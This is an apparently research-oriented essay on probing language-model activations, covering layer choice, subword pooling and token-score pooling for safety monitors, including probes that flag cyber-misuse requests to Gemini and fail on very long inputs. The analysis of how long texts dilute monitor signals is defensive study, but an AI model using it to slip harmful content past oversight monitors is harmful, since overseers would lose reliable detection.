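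One would conclude from the last token alone that the model registers the forbidden concept early and then mostly drops it, but from the mean that the concept persists. Both patterns can exist in the same activations because the mean includes the tokens that name the concept. Those tokens may carry its meaning at every layer, whether or not the model uses it later. In support of this, Ramnauth and Scassellati found the largest increase, 0.81, when they used only the tokens associated with the concept. Instructions that described the concept without naming it also raised the probe's output, so the name isn't essential, although a description contains related words.

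The last token is better for studying what could influence the model's next word, and the mean is better for testing whether the concept can be recovered from the text at all. The sizes 0.28 and 0.63 aren't strictly comparable because they come from different probes.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on other tokens. Each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel. When the prompt forbade the concept, attention to the concept's tokens was 0.002 lower on average across heads than when the prompt asked for it, but 0.068 higher in one head in layer 14.

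Different kinds of words can also have different profiles. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) estimated how much each position in a ten-word window contributes to predicting the next word. They moved the window along each text so that every word appeared in every position. In the early layers of four models, the last two positions accounted for 30–40% of the total contribution, compared with 20% if all positions mattered equally. Their share rose with depth, and at the final layer the last position alone accounted for nearly all of the total.

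Through most of the layers, function words, such as "the" and "of", contributed relatively more when they were near the end of the window, while content words, such as nouns and verbs, contributed relatively more near the start. These differences disappeared only at the final layer, where almost all of the contribution comes from the last position.

The overall profile didn't show this difference between function and content words. It was almost identical across eight texts and a version with the words shuffled, with correlations above 0.99. Shuffling keeps the proportions of function and content words the same, so it can't reveal a difference between them. The correlations show that the average is reproducible, but it may still not describe either kind of word.

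### Larger activations in later layers

In most current models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The vector is therefore the sum of everything added so far, and it tends to get longer, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that the sum of L independent outputs of length 1 has a length of about √L. For 64 outputs, that is about 8. Real growth is often faster, and *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) puts it at several orders of magnitude in many models.

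The growth in activation length has little effect on what the model computes. Each layer first rescales its input to a standard size, so the vector's direction matters far more than its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out. But the growth distorts comparisons between layers in raw units. Suppose changing one word in a prompt moves the activation by 10% of its length at every layer. If the length grows from 1 to 8, the raw change grows from 0.1 to 0.8, and the last layer looks eight times as sensitive as the first. An average of the raw changes over all layers would mostly reflect the late ones. Training a separate probe at each layer largely avoids the problem, because each probe's weights adapt to the scale of its layer.

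*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) shows how large the distortion can be by measuring how much random noise can be added to each layer's activations before a probe stops working. In OLMo-2 1B, typical activations grow about eightfold with depth, so the same amount of noise disturbs a late layer much less. In raw units, late layers seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones. After the noise was scaled to each layer's activations, the ratio was close to 2.

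The same problem may affect *Fairness Pruning*, by Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026). They gave three small models pairs of prompts that differed in one demographic word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim" in a sentence about a job applicant. They recorded the activations of neurons in the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. A neuron's bias score is the absolute difference between its mean activations for the two prompts, averaged over all pairs. The final layer had the highest mean score in all 30 combinations of model, language and demographic category.

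Martra and colleagues don't adjust this score for the typical size of activations in each layer. They also define a second score, but don't use it to choose neurons for their main experiments. It rescales the bias scores with one minimum and one maximum for the whole model, so the order of the layers doesn't change.

They measured neurons after the layer had rescaled its input, so the growth described above can affect those neurons only indirectly. After rescaling, a layer multiplies its input by learned weights, and Srivastava and Kanan found in 16 models that these weights grow with depth, especially before the feed-forward block. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) found that the mean absolute activation of feed-forward neurons was low in early layers and higher in deep ones. So the final layer may have the highest bias scores partly because it has the largest activations.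 Larger activations are probably noisier too, and noise alone raises an average of absolute values.

One observation seems to count against this explanation. Each neuron's activation is the product of two quantities. Martra and colleagues measured the two separately and often found the highest scores in middle layers. They conclude that the multiplication filters the bias signal and concentrates it at the end of the model. But multiplication also exaggerates differences in scale, since doubling both quantities makes the product four times as large.

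Their interventions don't settle the question either. They switched off the 20 highest-scoring neurons for religion in Llama-3.2-3B, which cut one measure of religious bias from 6.0% to 1.5%. But they chose those neurons by the same raw score, so neurons in other layers may matter as much. A simple check would be to divide each score by the typical activation in its layer. Another would be to test whether scores also peak in the final layer when the prompts differ in a neutral word.

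### The case for combining layers

If the information for a task is spread over many layers, choosing one layer loses some of it. Tenney and colleagues addressed this with a weighted sum of the layers, in which the probe learns one positive weight per layer and the weights add up to 1. For tasks such as classifying the relation between two phrases, the learned weights were nearly uniform. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that such weights mostly change smoothly from one layer to the next, even though the probe has no information about the order of the layers. This suggests that BERT adds and removes useful information gradually.

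The learned weights may not show where a model does its work, since the layers with the largest weights can differ from those with the largest gains, which are used to compute the expected layer. In the 24-layer BERT, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that shallow clues are enough for many easy examples, which would explain the early gains. In models whose activations grow across layers, a layer's contribution also depends on the length of its vector. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 8 contributes 1.6, twice as much as a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 1.

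Equal weights aren't neutral either. Because each layer adds to a running total, whatever layer 1 adds is still part of the total at every later layer, unless a later layer cancels it. The last layer's addition appears only once. In the plain mean of the activations after each of L layers, the addition made by layer t has a weight of

(L − t + 1) / L.

Each layer adds a vector to a running total, so an average of the activations after each of 32 layers gives the vector from layer 1 a weight of 1, the one from layer 16 a weight of 0.53, and the one from layer 32 a weight of 0.03. Longer vectors from late layers can offset this. Subtracting the activation before a layer from the activation after it gives that layer's contribution. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) did this for Llama 3.1 70B and found that, relative to the running total, contributions drop sharply near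 the middle and stay small until the last few layers.

An equal average can still be good enough for a practical purpose. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) simulated a test in which men asked mostly easy questions and women mostly hard ones, while the speaker's gender had no effect on the quality of the answers. The raw scores were 12% higher for men. Liu then adjusted for the content of the questions, represented by the mean activation over all tokens in the first, middle and last layers, and the gap fell to 0.3%. A different representation, taken from the model's prediction of a one-word summary, reduced the gap to zero, so the result doesn't show that combining layers was necessary.

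The evidence for learned weights in newer models comes mainly from Meyoyan and Del Corro, whose probes combine tokens and then layers. On toxic prompts, learned weights raised F1 from 77.4 to 79.2 in GPT-OSS-20B and from 73.2 to 80.9 in Qwen3-30B. The advantage was larger when they trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another, with F1 rising from 53.3 to 64.8 in Llama-3.2-3B. But the learned probes replace the fixed rules for both tokens and layers at once, so these figures can't show how much of the gain comes from weighting the layers.

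Their simpler learned probe also cannot select a single layer. It gives each layer a score between −1 and 1 and converts the scores into weights with an exponential function, so the largest weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times the smallest. In a model with 28 layers plus the input vectors, any one layer can receive at most 21% of the total weight.

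## What is lost or added when the pieces of a split word are averaged?

At each layer, a word that the tokenizer has split has several vectors, one for each piece. To get one vector for the word, an analyst has to pick one of these or combine them all. Using the last piece's vector is usually better for studying grammar, and averaging is usually better for studying meaning. But averaging can make two groups of words look different merely because the tokenizer splits the words in one group into more pieces.

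### How a tokenizer splits words

A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from a large body of text. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The resulting pieces needn't be meaningful. In *Contextual morphologically-guided tokenization for Latin encoder models*, Hudspeth, Burns and O’Connor (2026) tested a related method called WordPiece on Latin words and found that its pieces exactly matched the stem and endings of only 20% of the words.

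Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, report that the tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, splits 14% of words in English, 67% in Finnish and 76% in Korean. They compared nine ways of getting one vector per word. Three use only the end pieces: the first, the last, or the last two joined end to end. Three combine all the pieces by taking the sum, the mean or the largest value in each dimension. The other three are learned from data. One mixes the first and last pieces in learned proportions that are the same for every word, one uses an attention network to give each piece its own weight, and one uses a small recurrent network that reads the pieces in order.

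### Grammar and the last piece

Ács and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model, without changing the models. In 14 tasks, the classifier had to identify a grammatical feature of a word, such as its case, gender or verb form. Classifiers were more accurate with the word's last piece than with its first in every task except Arabic case. The difference was largest for the case of Finnish nouns, where there were 12 possible answers. At layer 6 of mBERT, accuracy on this task was 33.0% with the first piece and 90.7% with the last.

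Finnish marks case with endings, so "talossa" means "in the house" and "talosta" means "out of the house". If the tokenizer cuts both words after "talo", their first pieces are identical. In mBERT's lowest layers, the last piece was up to eight times as accurate as the first, but the gap narrowed with depth. mBERT reads the whole sentence at once, so the first piece can pick up information about the ending as it passes through the layers, which would explain the narrowing. In a model that generates text, extra layers can't give the first piece this information, because the ending comes later.

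Using the first piece can also fail because that piece may contain none of the word's text. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer adds a marker to the start of every word, and this marker becomes a separate token for 87% of Chinese words and 93% of Japanese words. An analyst who takes the first piece of such a word gets the marker's vector.

The same experiment is less conclusive about the mean. The attention network gave the last piece the largest weight for more than 80% of words. It was the most accurate method for grammar, but it was significantly better than only a few of the others. The choice of method also mattered little for recognising the names of people, places and organisations, except in the first few layers.

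Ács and colleagues compared all nine methods only at layer 6. They chose that layer by averaging the layer numbers from 0 to 12, weighting each by its accuracy, whereas the expected layer of Tenney and colleagues weights each layer by how much it improves the score. The average Ács and colleagues used could hardly have been far from 6. Even if accuracy rose steadily from 60% at layer 0 to 90% at layer 12, the average would be only about 6.5. The result is therefore poor evidence that layer 6 is the best place to compare the methods.

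*Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024) compared the last piece of a word with a weighted average of its pieces on 43 grammatical tasks in 17 languages. Classifiers were more accurate with the last piece, averaging 82.57% on the final layer of mT5. The paper also tested ByT5, a version of mT5 that reads text byte by byte, so that a ten-letter English word has ten vectors. Classifiers using only the last byte averaged 82.86%, so by the final layer the vector of a single letter can contain much of the word's grammar.

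### A case where the tokenizer changes the answer

In an experiment on Latin, Hudspeth and colleagues found that the best choice among the first piece, the last piece and the mean can depend on where the tokenizer splits words. They trained eight models that differed only in their tokenizers. Four of the tokenizers received words that a grammar program had already cut into stems and endings. The other four did not, although two had a list of Latin endings added to their vocabularies. The researchers then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on two tasks, using the first piece, the last piece or the mean to represent each word. The averages below are for texts unlike those used in fine-tuning.

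| Task and tokenizers | First piece | Last piece | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, words not cut beforehand | 77.2 | 78.4 | 76.4 |
| Grammar, words cut into stem and endings | 81.5 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
| Names, words not cut beforehand | 31.0 | 34.6 | 31.2 |
| Names, words cut into stem and endings | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 |

The grammar scores are the percentage of words for which the model got every feature right. Scores for the mean were lower than those for the last piece, by 2.0 points with the ordinary tokenizers and 3.0 points with those that separated the endings. Dilution would produce this pattern, because averaging loses more grammatical information when that information is more cleanly confined to one piece.

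The scores for names are F1 scores for finding people, places and groups in a poem by Ovid. The last piece scored best with all four ordinary tokenizers, but the mean scored best with three of the four tokenizers that separated the endings. A likely reason is that the mean includes the stem, while a separate ending carries little information about who or what the word names because thousands of other words share it.

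This second result is shaky, however. Hudspeth and colleagues trained only one model per tokenizer, and in two of the three cases the mean was ahead by less than 1.5 points. In the third it was ahead by 4.3 points, but with a closely related tokenizer it was behind by 4.8. In *LAMB*, McCarthy (2026) fine-tuned 15 models on the same task with several random seeds. On the poem, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 points, enough to account for most of these differences.

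McCarthy also compared the first piece, the last piece and the attention network of Ács and colleagues, but did not test the mean. The choice affected the labelling of finer features such as case and tense, by an amount that varied from model to model, but had no detectable overall effect on labelling word classes such as noun and verb.

These effects are far smaller than the 58-point gap for Finnish case, partly because a model can learn during fine-tuning to move the relevant information into whichever piece the classifier uses. Probing leaves the model unchanged, so the choice of piece matters more.

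### Word meaning and the mean

The mean did better in an experiment on word similarity. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, built a single vector for each word by collecting sentences that contained it, combining its pieces within each sentence, and then combining the results across sentences. They tried the mean, the last piece, and the smallest or largest value in each dimension for combining pieces, and the mean, smallest or largest values for combining sentences. They also tried giving the model the word alone.

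They judged the vectors on 4,917 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity or relatedness, by checking whether the cosines ranked the pairs in the same order as the ratings. Taking the mean at both steps worked best on all four sets of word pairs, and the pattern held across the other models they tested. It also beat giving the model the word by itself by a wide margin. (They went on to measure social bias with the same vectors.)

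Using more sentences improved the results. The four sets contain 2,005 different words, so 10,000 sentences is about five per word and a million is about 500. For the 12-layer BERT, the rank correlation with human ratings on one set of nouns rose from 0.52 with 10,000 sentences to 0.70 with 100,000 and 0.72 with a million. On a set of verbs, it rose from 0.30 to 0.35 to 0.39.

The best layer also moved as the number of sentences grew. For the 24-layer BERT on one set of word pairs, it was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences, layer 6 with 500,000 and layer 15 with a million. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a word's vector varies more from sentence to sentence in later layers, so it takes more sentences to average that variation out. An analyst who used only a few sentences might mistake this noise for evidence that later layers contain little about word meaning.

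The test favours averaging over contexts, because people rated the words without seeing them in a sentence. If 45 of 50 sentences use "bank" in the financial sense and five use it for a riverside, 90% of the vectors in the mean come from the financial sense. The mean may suit a question about the word in general, but it would be a poor guide to what the model represents in a sentence about a river. The test is also stronger evidence about averaging over contexts than over pieces, because tokenizers leave most common English words whole.

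### Why the two kinds of information behave differently

Suppose a word has k pieces, each with independent noise of the same size, so that averaging divides the noise by √k. If only the last piece carries a grammatical signal, averaging divides that signal by k, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of √k, which is half for a word of four pieces. If every piece carries the same signal about the word's meaning, averaging preserves that signal, and the ratio rises by a factor of √k, which doubles it for the same word.

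Real pieces fit this description only roughly. The layers pass information between pieces, so some of the grammatical information spreads beyond the ending, and noise in one piece is related to noise in the next. Some words also mark grammar at the front or in the middle. But the calculation explains why neither rule is best for every purpose, and why the difference between them should grow with the number of pieces.

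### How averaging can create a difference between groups

Averaging more pieces may remove more noise, so words split into more pieces may get less noisy vectors. This matters when comparing groups of words that the tokenizer splits differently.

Suppose every piece of every word consists of the same shared vector u, of length 1, plus independent noise of length 1. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, independent noise vectors are almost at right angles to u and to one another. The mean of k pieces is therefore u plus noise of length 1/√k, and its cosine with u is

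1/√(1 + 1/k) = √(k/(k + 1)).

This is 0.71 for one piece, 0.82 for two and 0.89 for four. Words with more pieces look closer to u, even though every piece of every word contains the same amount of u.

Now suppose the words are first names, and the analyst measures how close each name is to a direction representing pleasant words. If that direction has a cosine of 0.3 with u, one-piece names will have an average cosine of 0.21 with it and four-piece names 0.27. An effect size divides this gap of 0.06 by the spread of the data, which is also small. In a model with 768 numbers per vector, noise gives the cosines within each group a standard deviation of only about 0.02. With two equally large groups, the difference in the number of pieces would by itself produce an effect size of about 1.6, close to the maximum of 2.

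The difference arises because the cosine divides by the length of the mean vector. That length is 1.41 for one piece and 1.12 for four, because the mean of four pieces contains less noise. The average dot product with the pleasant direction is 0.3 for both groups, so in this example an analyst could detect the problem by also comparing dot products.

This is an idealisation, and real names could show the opposite pattern. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, note that BERT's tokenizer keeps "Nancy" whole, while GPT-2's splits it into "N" and "ancy". The piece "N" begins all sorts of words, so its vector may contain less of what names have in common. If the pieces of split names contained only half as much of u, a two-piece name would have a cosine of 0.58 with u, below the 0.71 of an unsplit name. The formula therefore shows that the number of pieces can affect the result, but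 not which group will look more pleasant.

### First names

Tokenizers split first names unequally across demographic groups. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 12 tokenizers using names from Florida's voter register. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear demographic association, 65% of those associated with non-Hispanic White men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12% of those associated with non-Hispanic Black women.

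The names' frequency and length account for only part of this gap. After adjusting for both, Nayeem and Rafiei found that the odds of being a single token were 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black people as for those associated with White people. The odds were 3.36 times as high for names associated with men as for those associated with women.

A name's token count is therefore confounded with race, gender and rarity. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, an early study by Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), showed that tokenizers are more likely to split less common names and that models associate such names with more negative sentiment, according to *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023). That leaves open whether the number of tokens itself matters.

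An and Rudinger tried to separate the effects of token count and demographics. They chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and token count. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and recorded which wrong answers were chosen by a BERT model fine-tuned on such questions. For example, with "Nichelle" in the question, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers that contained the word "violent". This gave each name several hundred error rates, one per word.

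The researchers then tested whether these lists revealed a name's group. For each pair of groups, they averaged the lists of three random names from each group and assigned every name to the nearer average. An accuracy of 50% would mean the model treated the two groups alike. For most pairs, accuracy was close to 100%, whether the groups differed in race, gender or token count. For example, the method perfectly separated single-token names of Black women from those of White women. However, it could not distinguish single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2.

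The model treats names from different demographic groups differently even when they have the same number of tokens, and it treats names with different numbers of tokens differently even within one demographic group. The second finding may partly reflect rarity, since the groups were not defined by how common the names are. But neither finding can be an artefact of pooling, because An and Rudinger measured the model's answers and never averaged the pieces of a name.

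Nayeem and Rafiei controlled for rarity more directly. They formed 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one name of two or three tokens. The names in each pair were associated with the same race and gender and were similar in length and in frequency on the voter register. They put each name into a short case file, such as a fellowship application, followed by a sentence that began "In one adjective," and ended with the name and "seems". At an intermediate layer, they recorded which adjectives the model was leaning towards and weighted each by its strength, such as 5.00 for "excellent" and 0.94 for "promising". They used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and layers and the other half for the results.

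The single-token names scored higher on all four topics, by 0.131 for promise as a fellow, 0.072 for competence in a job application, 0.059 for concern about a patient and 0.051 for trustworthiness as a borrower. The gaps were positive in all eight demographic groups. The measurement uses only the vector at "seems", so it doesn't involve averaging over pieces either.

These figures are averages over three models and mainly reflect Qwen3-4B, where the gaps were between 0.154 and 0.366. The gaps were at most 0.026 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap for borrowers was negative in Ministral-3-3B. A higher score isn't always better for the person, since in the medical case it means that words like "worried" and "ill" are more probable. By the final output, the gaps for job applicants and patients had changed sign. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting causes the gaps, because they couldn't observe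 how often each name appeared in the training data.

An analyst who averages the pieces of names and compares demographic groups may therefore measure three things at once: the model's associations with the groups, any difference in how it processes split names, and the arithmetic effect of averaging. Comparing only names with the same number of pieces removes the averaging effect and holds the processing difference roughly constant. But single-token names are such a small share of some groups' names that they may not be typical of the rest. Using the representation of a token after the name, as Nayeem and Rafiei did, works for any name and avoids the averaging effect, but it doesn't remove any effect that splitting has on the model's processing.

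## What happens to a signal that sits in a few tokens of a long text?

A monitor has to give a whole document one score, and a document can have a million tokens. If only a short passage matters, averaging dilutes its signal more as the text gets longer. Rules that favour the highest-scoring tokens avoid this, but they tend to raise more false alarms on long texts.

### Formulas for pooling token scores

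Suppose a probe scores each of the T tokens in a text, giving s(1) to s(T). The common rules combine these scores as follows, where Σ is a sum over all tokens.

| Rule | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | Σ s(t) / T |
| Maximum | The largest s(t) |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest mean of any n neighbouring scores |
| Softmax | Σ e^(c·s(t)) s(t) / Σ e^(c·s(t)) |
| Attention | Σ e^(a(t)) s(t) / Σ e^(a(t)), where a(t) = q · h(t) |

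Softmax and attention pooling are weighted means. In softmax pooling, a token's weight depends on its score. The result is the plain mean when c = 0 and approaches the maximum as c grows. In attention pooling, the weight depends on a separate direction, q, which the probe learns from data. A token can then get a large weight and a low score, which is useful if the token is evidence that the text is harmless.

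Six tokens with scores of 0, 0, 6, 6, 0 and 0 have a mean of 2, a maximum of 6 and a highest two-token rolling mean of 6. If only one token scores 6, the maximum is still 6, but the highest rolling mean drops to 3. The highest rolling mean is therefore larger for a run of high scores than for an isolated one.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared all five rules with the last token. They believed they were the first to apply softmax pooling and rolling means to activations.

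### Probes that watch Gemini for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues built probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained nearly all the probes on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, because the activations for their long texts would not fit in the training hardware's memory. They then tested the probes on long inputs too. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

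Most of these probes have several heads, and each head scores every token with its own weights. The probe pools each head's scores separately and adds the results. The table shows how many harmful inputs each probe missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

| Probe | Long harmful, missed | Long harmless, flagged | Short harmful, missed | Short harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% |
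| Linear, maximum of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.01% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% |
| Attention, trained on long texts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% |
| Trained with attention, then read with the maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 1.88% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.3% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 1.12% |
| Rolling windows (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% |

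The probes differ by a few percentage points on short inputs, but on long inputs some probes miss nearly every harmful input and one probe flags most of the harmless ones.

The two linear probes show most clearly that pooling caused the misses. Kramár and colleagues fitted both with mean pooling and changed only how they read the scores. For the second probe, they took the highest value of a running average in which each new token's score counts for half. Misses on long inputs fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, so the activations contained the signal and the mean had lost it. False alarms, however, rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. Similarly, an attention-trained probe read with the maximum had no misses but 43.97% false alarms.

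Averaging over test sets nearly hides the failure on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues rank the probes by a weighted average of their error rates on nine test sets, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary requests. The plain attention probe scored 3.53% and the selected probe 2.64%, a gap of less than one point, although their miss rates on long harmful inputs differ by 85 points.

### Why attention weights get diluted

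An attention probe can learn to concentrate on the tokens that matter, so its 87.88% miss rate may seem surprising. But its weights have to add up to 1 over the whole text. Suppose k harmful tokens have attention values a(t) that exceed those of all other tokens by d. Their share of the total weight is

k·e^d / (k·e^d + T − k).

With k = 20 harmful tokens and a gap of d = 5, the harmful tokens get 75% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in one of 900,000. They would need d = 10.7 to get half the weight in the longer text. Training on short texts does little to make the probe learn such a large gap.

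In Kramár and colleagues' results, the plain attention probe flagged 0.0% of the harmless long inputs. This is evidence against their claim that softmax weighting makes attention probes flag too many long texts.

An attention probe can handle long texts when its training data includes them. One trained this way missed only 1.34% of harmful long inputs and flagged 1.17% of harmless ones, but including long texts made training 22 times as expensive.

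### Why the maximum raises false alarms

Even if no token in a text is harmful, the highest of many noisy scores can be large. Let M be the largest of T noise scores, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and write E for an expected value. For any positive number λ,

e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ T·e^(λ²σ²/2).

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The right-hand one holds because the largest of T positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

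E[M] ≤ (ln T)/λ + λσ²/2.

The right side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln T)/σ, so

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln T).

The bound is 3.0σ for 100 tokens and 5.3σ for a million. If the scores are independent, the expected maximum is a little lower, about 2.5σ and 4.9σ.

This growth is slow, but it matters a lot if the threshold stays the same. Suppose an alarm goes off at 4σ. About three in 100,000 harmless tokens exceed that, so a text of 100 tokens causes a false alarm about 0.3% of the time. A text of a million tokens contains about 32 such tokens on average, so a false alarm is almost certain. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts only, so their probes faced this problem.

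A threshold of 5.6σ would lower the false alarm rate for a million tokens to about 1%. The maximum can therefore work on long texts if harmful tokens score well above that level and the analyst sets the threshold for long texts. A monitor for texts of all lengths could also use a threshold that rises with length.

In real scores, large noise values may be more common than in a normal distribution, which would make the maximum grow faster. If the tail of the distribution falls off exponentially, for example, the maximum grows roughly in proportion to ln T, so it about triples between 100 and a million tokens. A long harmless text is also more likely to contain passages that really resemble an attack. The bound explains why false alarms should increase with length, but it can't predict a figure such as 82.14%.

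The number of heads probably contributed to that figure. Each head uses its own highest-scoring token, so a probe with 20 heads adds up 20 chance maxima from unrelated parts of the text. The version with fewer heads flagged 7.76%. In another pair of probes, trained with rolling windows but read with the maximum, the one with 20 heads also had more false alarms (6.53%, against 1.85% for the default of 10 heads). When Kramár and colleagues read this pair with rolling windows instead, the extra heads made little difference (1.0% against 1.23%).

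However, probes that use the maximum vary greatly with the random seed. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and reported the probe that did best on validation data, so part of the jump to 82.14% could be chance.

### What rolling windows change

Averaging n neighbouring scores before taking the maximum divides independent noise by √n. In the earlier example, a 20-token threat scored 5, the rest of a 10,000-token document scored −1, and token noise of 2 raised the highest harmless score to about 6.7. Averaging over windows of ten tokens reduces the noise to 0.63, so the highest harmless window averages about 1.5, while a window inside the threat still averages 5.

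The window has to be short enough that averaging doesn't hide the signal. If the threat were only two tokens long, the best ten-token window would average 0.2, which is below the highest harmless window. Noise in neighbouring tokens also tends to be correlated, so averaging over n tokens reduces it by less than a factor of √n.

The selected Gemini probe takes an attention-weighted mean within each window of ten tokens and then the maximum over windows. A harmful token therefore shares the weight with only nine others in its window, however long the text is. The running average used with the linear probe smooths much less, reducing independent noise by a factor of √3, as a three-token window would. This weaker smoothing may be one reason for the linear probe's higher false alarm rate.

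Kramár and colleagues also had an AI system generate and test about 2,500 probe designs, starting from the attention probe. It arrived at a similar design, which used a form of the maximum and missed 4.76% of harmful long inputs, with a false alarm rate of 1.72%. This design's overall error was not statistically distinguishable from the selected probe's, and both did significantly better than the plain attention probe and the linear mean. So the evidence for using some form of the maximum is stronger than the evidence for a window of exactly ten tokens.

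### When the mean or the last token is enough

Despite the Gemini results, the mean can be a good rule. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on conversations in which a model's response could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, softmax and the mean did best and differed little, while the last token did consistently poorly. The mean was the strongest when there was little training data. They think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum and rolling means came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been decisive.

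Bajwa and Poesio found much the same for high-stakes conversations with a smaller model. Their best probe with mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.755 for attention and 0.69 for the last token. For sycophancy, the last token was best, at 0.879. The replies in that dataset follow a template, and a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one mainly in its final words. Averaging dilutes that difference even in a reply of about a dozen tokens. The attention probe stayed competitive because it could learn which tokens to weight. In one example, it put 0.38 of its weight on the token that repeated the user's false answer.

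The maximum did worse than the last token in all six of Sadeghi and Becker's tests, and it was never better when they fitted the direction to averaged activations instead of last tokens. So fitting the direction at the wrong position may not fully explain the maximum's poor results.

The mean over tokens performed about as well as the last token, slightly worse for truthfulness and slightly, though not significantly, better for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment is spread throughout a review.

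Learned weights can also do worse than equal ones. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, wanted probes that would work on a new model without retraining. They described each token by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference examples, then trained probes on these features to predict whether a safety classifier would label the model's response unsafe. Attention pooling did consistently worse than the mean on both datasets.

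Bakker and Louizos suspected that unsafe responses were too rare for the probe to learn which tokens mattered. Giving the rare class more weight in training helped substantially but still left attention pooling behind mean pooling. On one dataset, attention pooling nearly matched mean pooling for short responses but did worse on long ones. The two methods performed similarly with ordinary activations instead of angles, so the result isn't evidence against attention pooling in general.

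These experiments differ from the Gemini test in how much of the text carries the evidence and how similar the test texts are to the training texts. In a high-stakes conversation, many tokens contribute to the signal, so averaging keeps it and reduces the noise. In a templated reply, the relevant words are always at the end, so the last token is enough. A harmful request in a text of several hundred thousand tokens takes up only a small share of them, and its position can vary. A probe trained on short texts has also not been trained to detect a request among so many other tokens.

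Kramár and colleagues' results support this explanation. They also tried their probe designs on 12 public classification tasks, such as judging the ethics of a described action, where the training and test texts came from the same source. On these tasks, the plain attention probe did slightly better than versions that used the maximum.

The best rule also depends on how the score is used. The mean worked best in Hazenoot and colleagues' paragraph test, but no rule was best for every topic when classifying single sentences. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the largest value in each dimension worked best for social topics and corporate governance.

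### Keeping more than the mean

Averaging token activations over a text discards how they vary within it. If the tokens of one text alternate between scores of 1 and −1 and those of another all score 0, both texts have a mean score of 0. Averaging the squared scores instead gives 1 for the first text and 0 for the second, which distinguishes them.

Covariance pooling extends this idea to many directions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* defines it as

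(XL)ᵀ(XR) / T,

where X has one row of activations per token, and L and R are learned matrices that reduce each activation to k numbers. For every token, the method multiplies each of the k numbers from L by each of the k numbers from R. It then averages the products over tokens. The result is a k × k table that contains information about which directions tend to be active together.

In that study, the probes estimated whether a model's forecasts of real events would be correct. Covariance probes separated correct forecasts from wrong ones about as well as attention probes did, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident. The chosen covariance probe had a calibration error of 0.044, meaning its probabilities differed from actual success rates by 4.4 percentage points on average. The model's own stated confidence had an error of 0.093.

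The evidence that covariance probes outperform mean-pooled probes is weaker. On a second model, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.768 for a mean-pooled probe at a nearby layer. On a third model, the researchers chose an attention probe.

Covariance pooling still averages over tokens, so it dilutes a short passage, but squaring gives high scores more weight. In the earlier example of a 20-token threat in 10,000 tokens, with token noise of 1, the threat shifts the mean score by 0.012, only 1.2 times the noise in that mean. It shifts the mean squared distance from the background score by 0.072, about five times the noise in that figure. This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the background score and that the noise is independent, so a real gain could be much smaller.

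### When one token dominates

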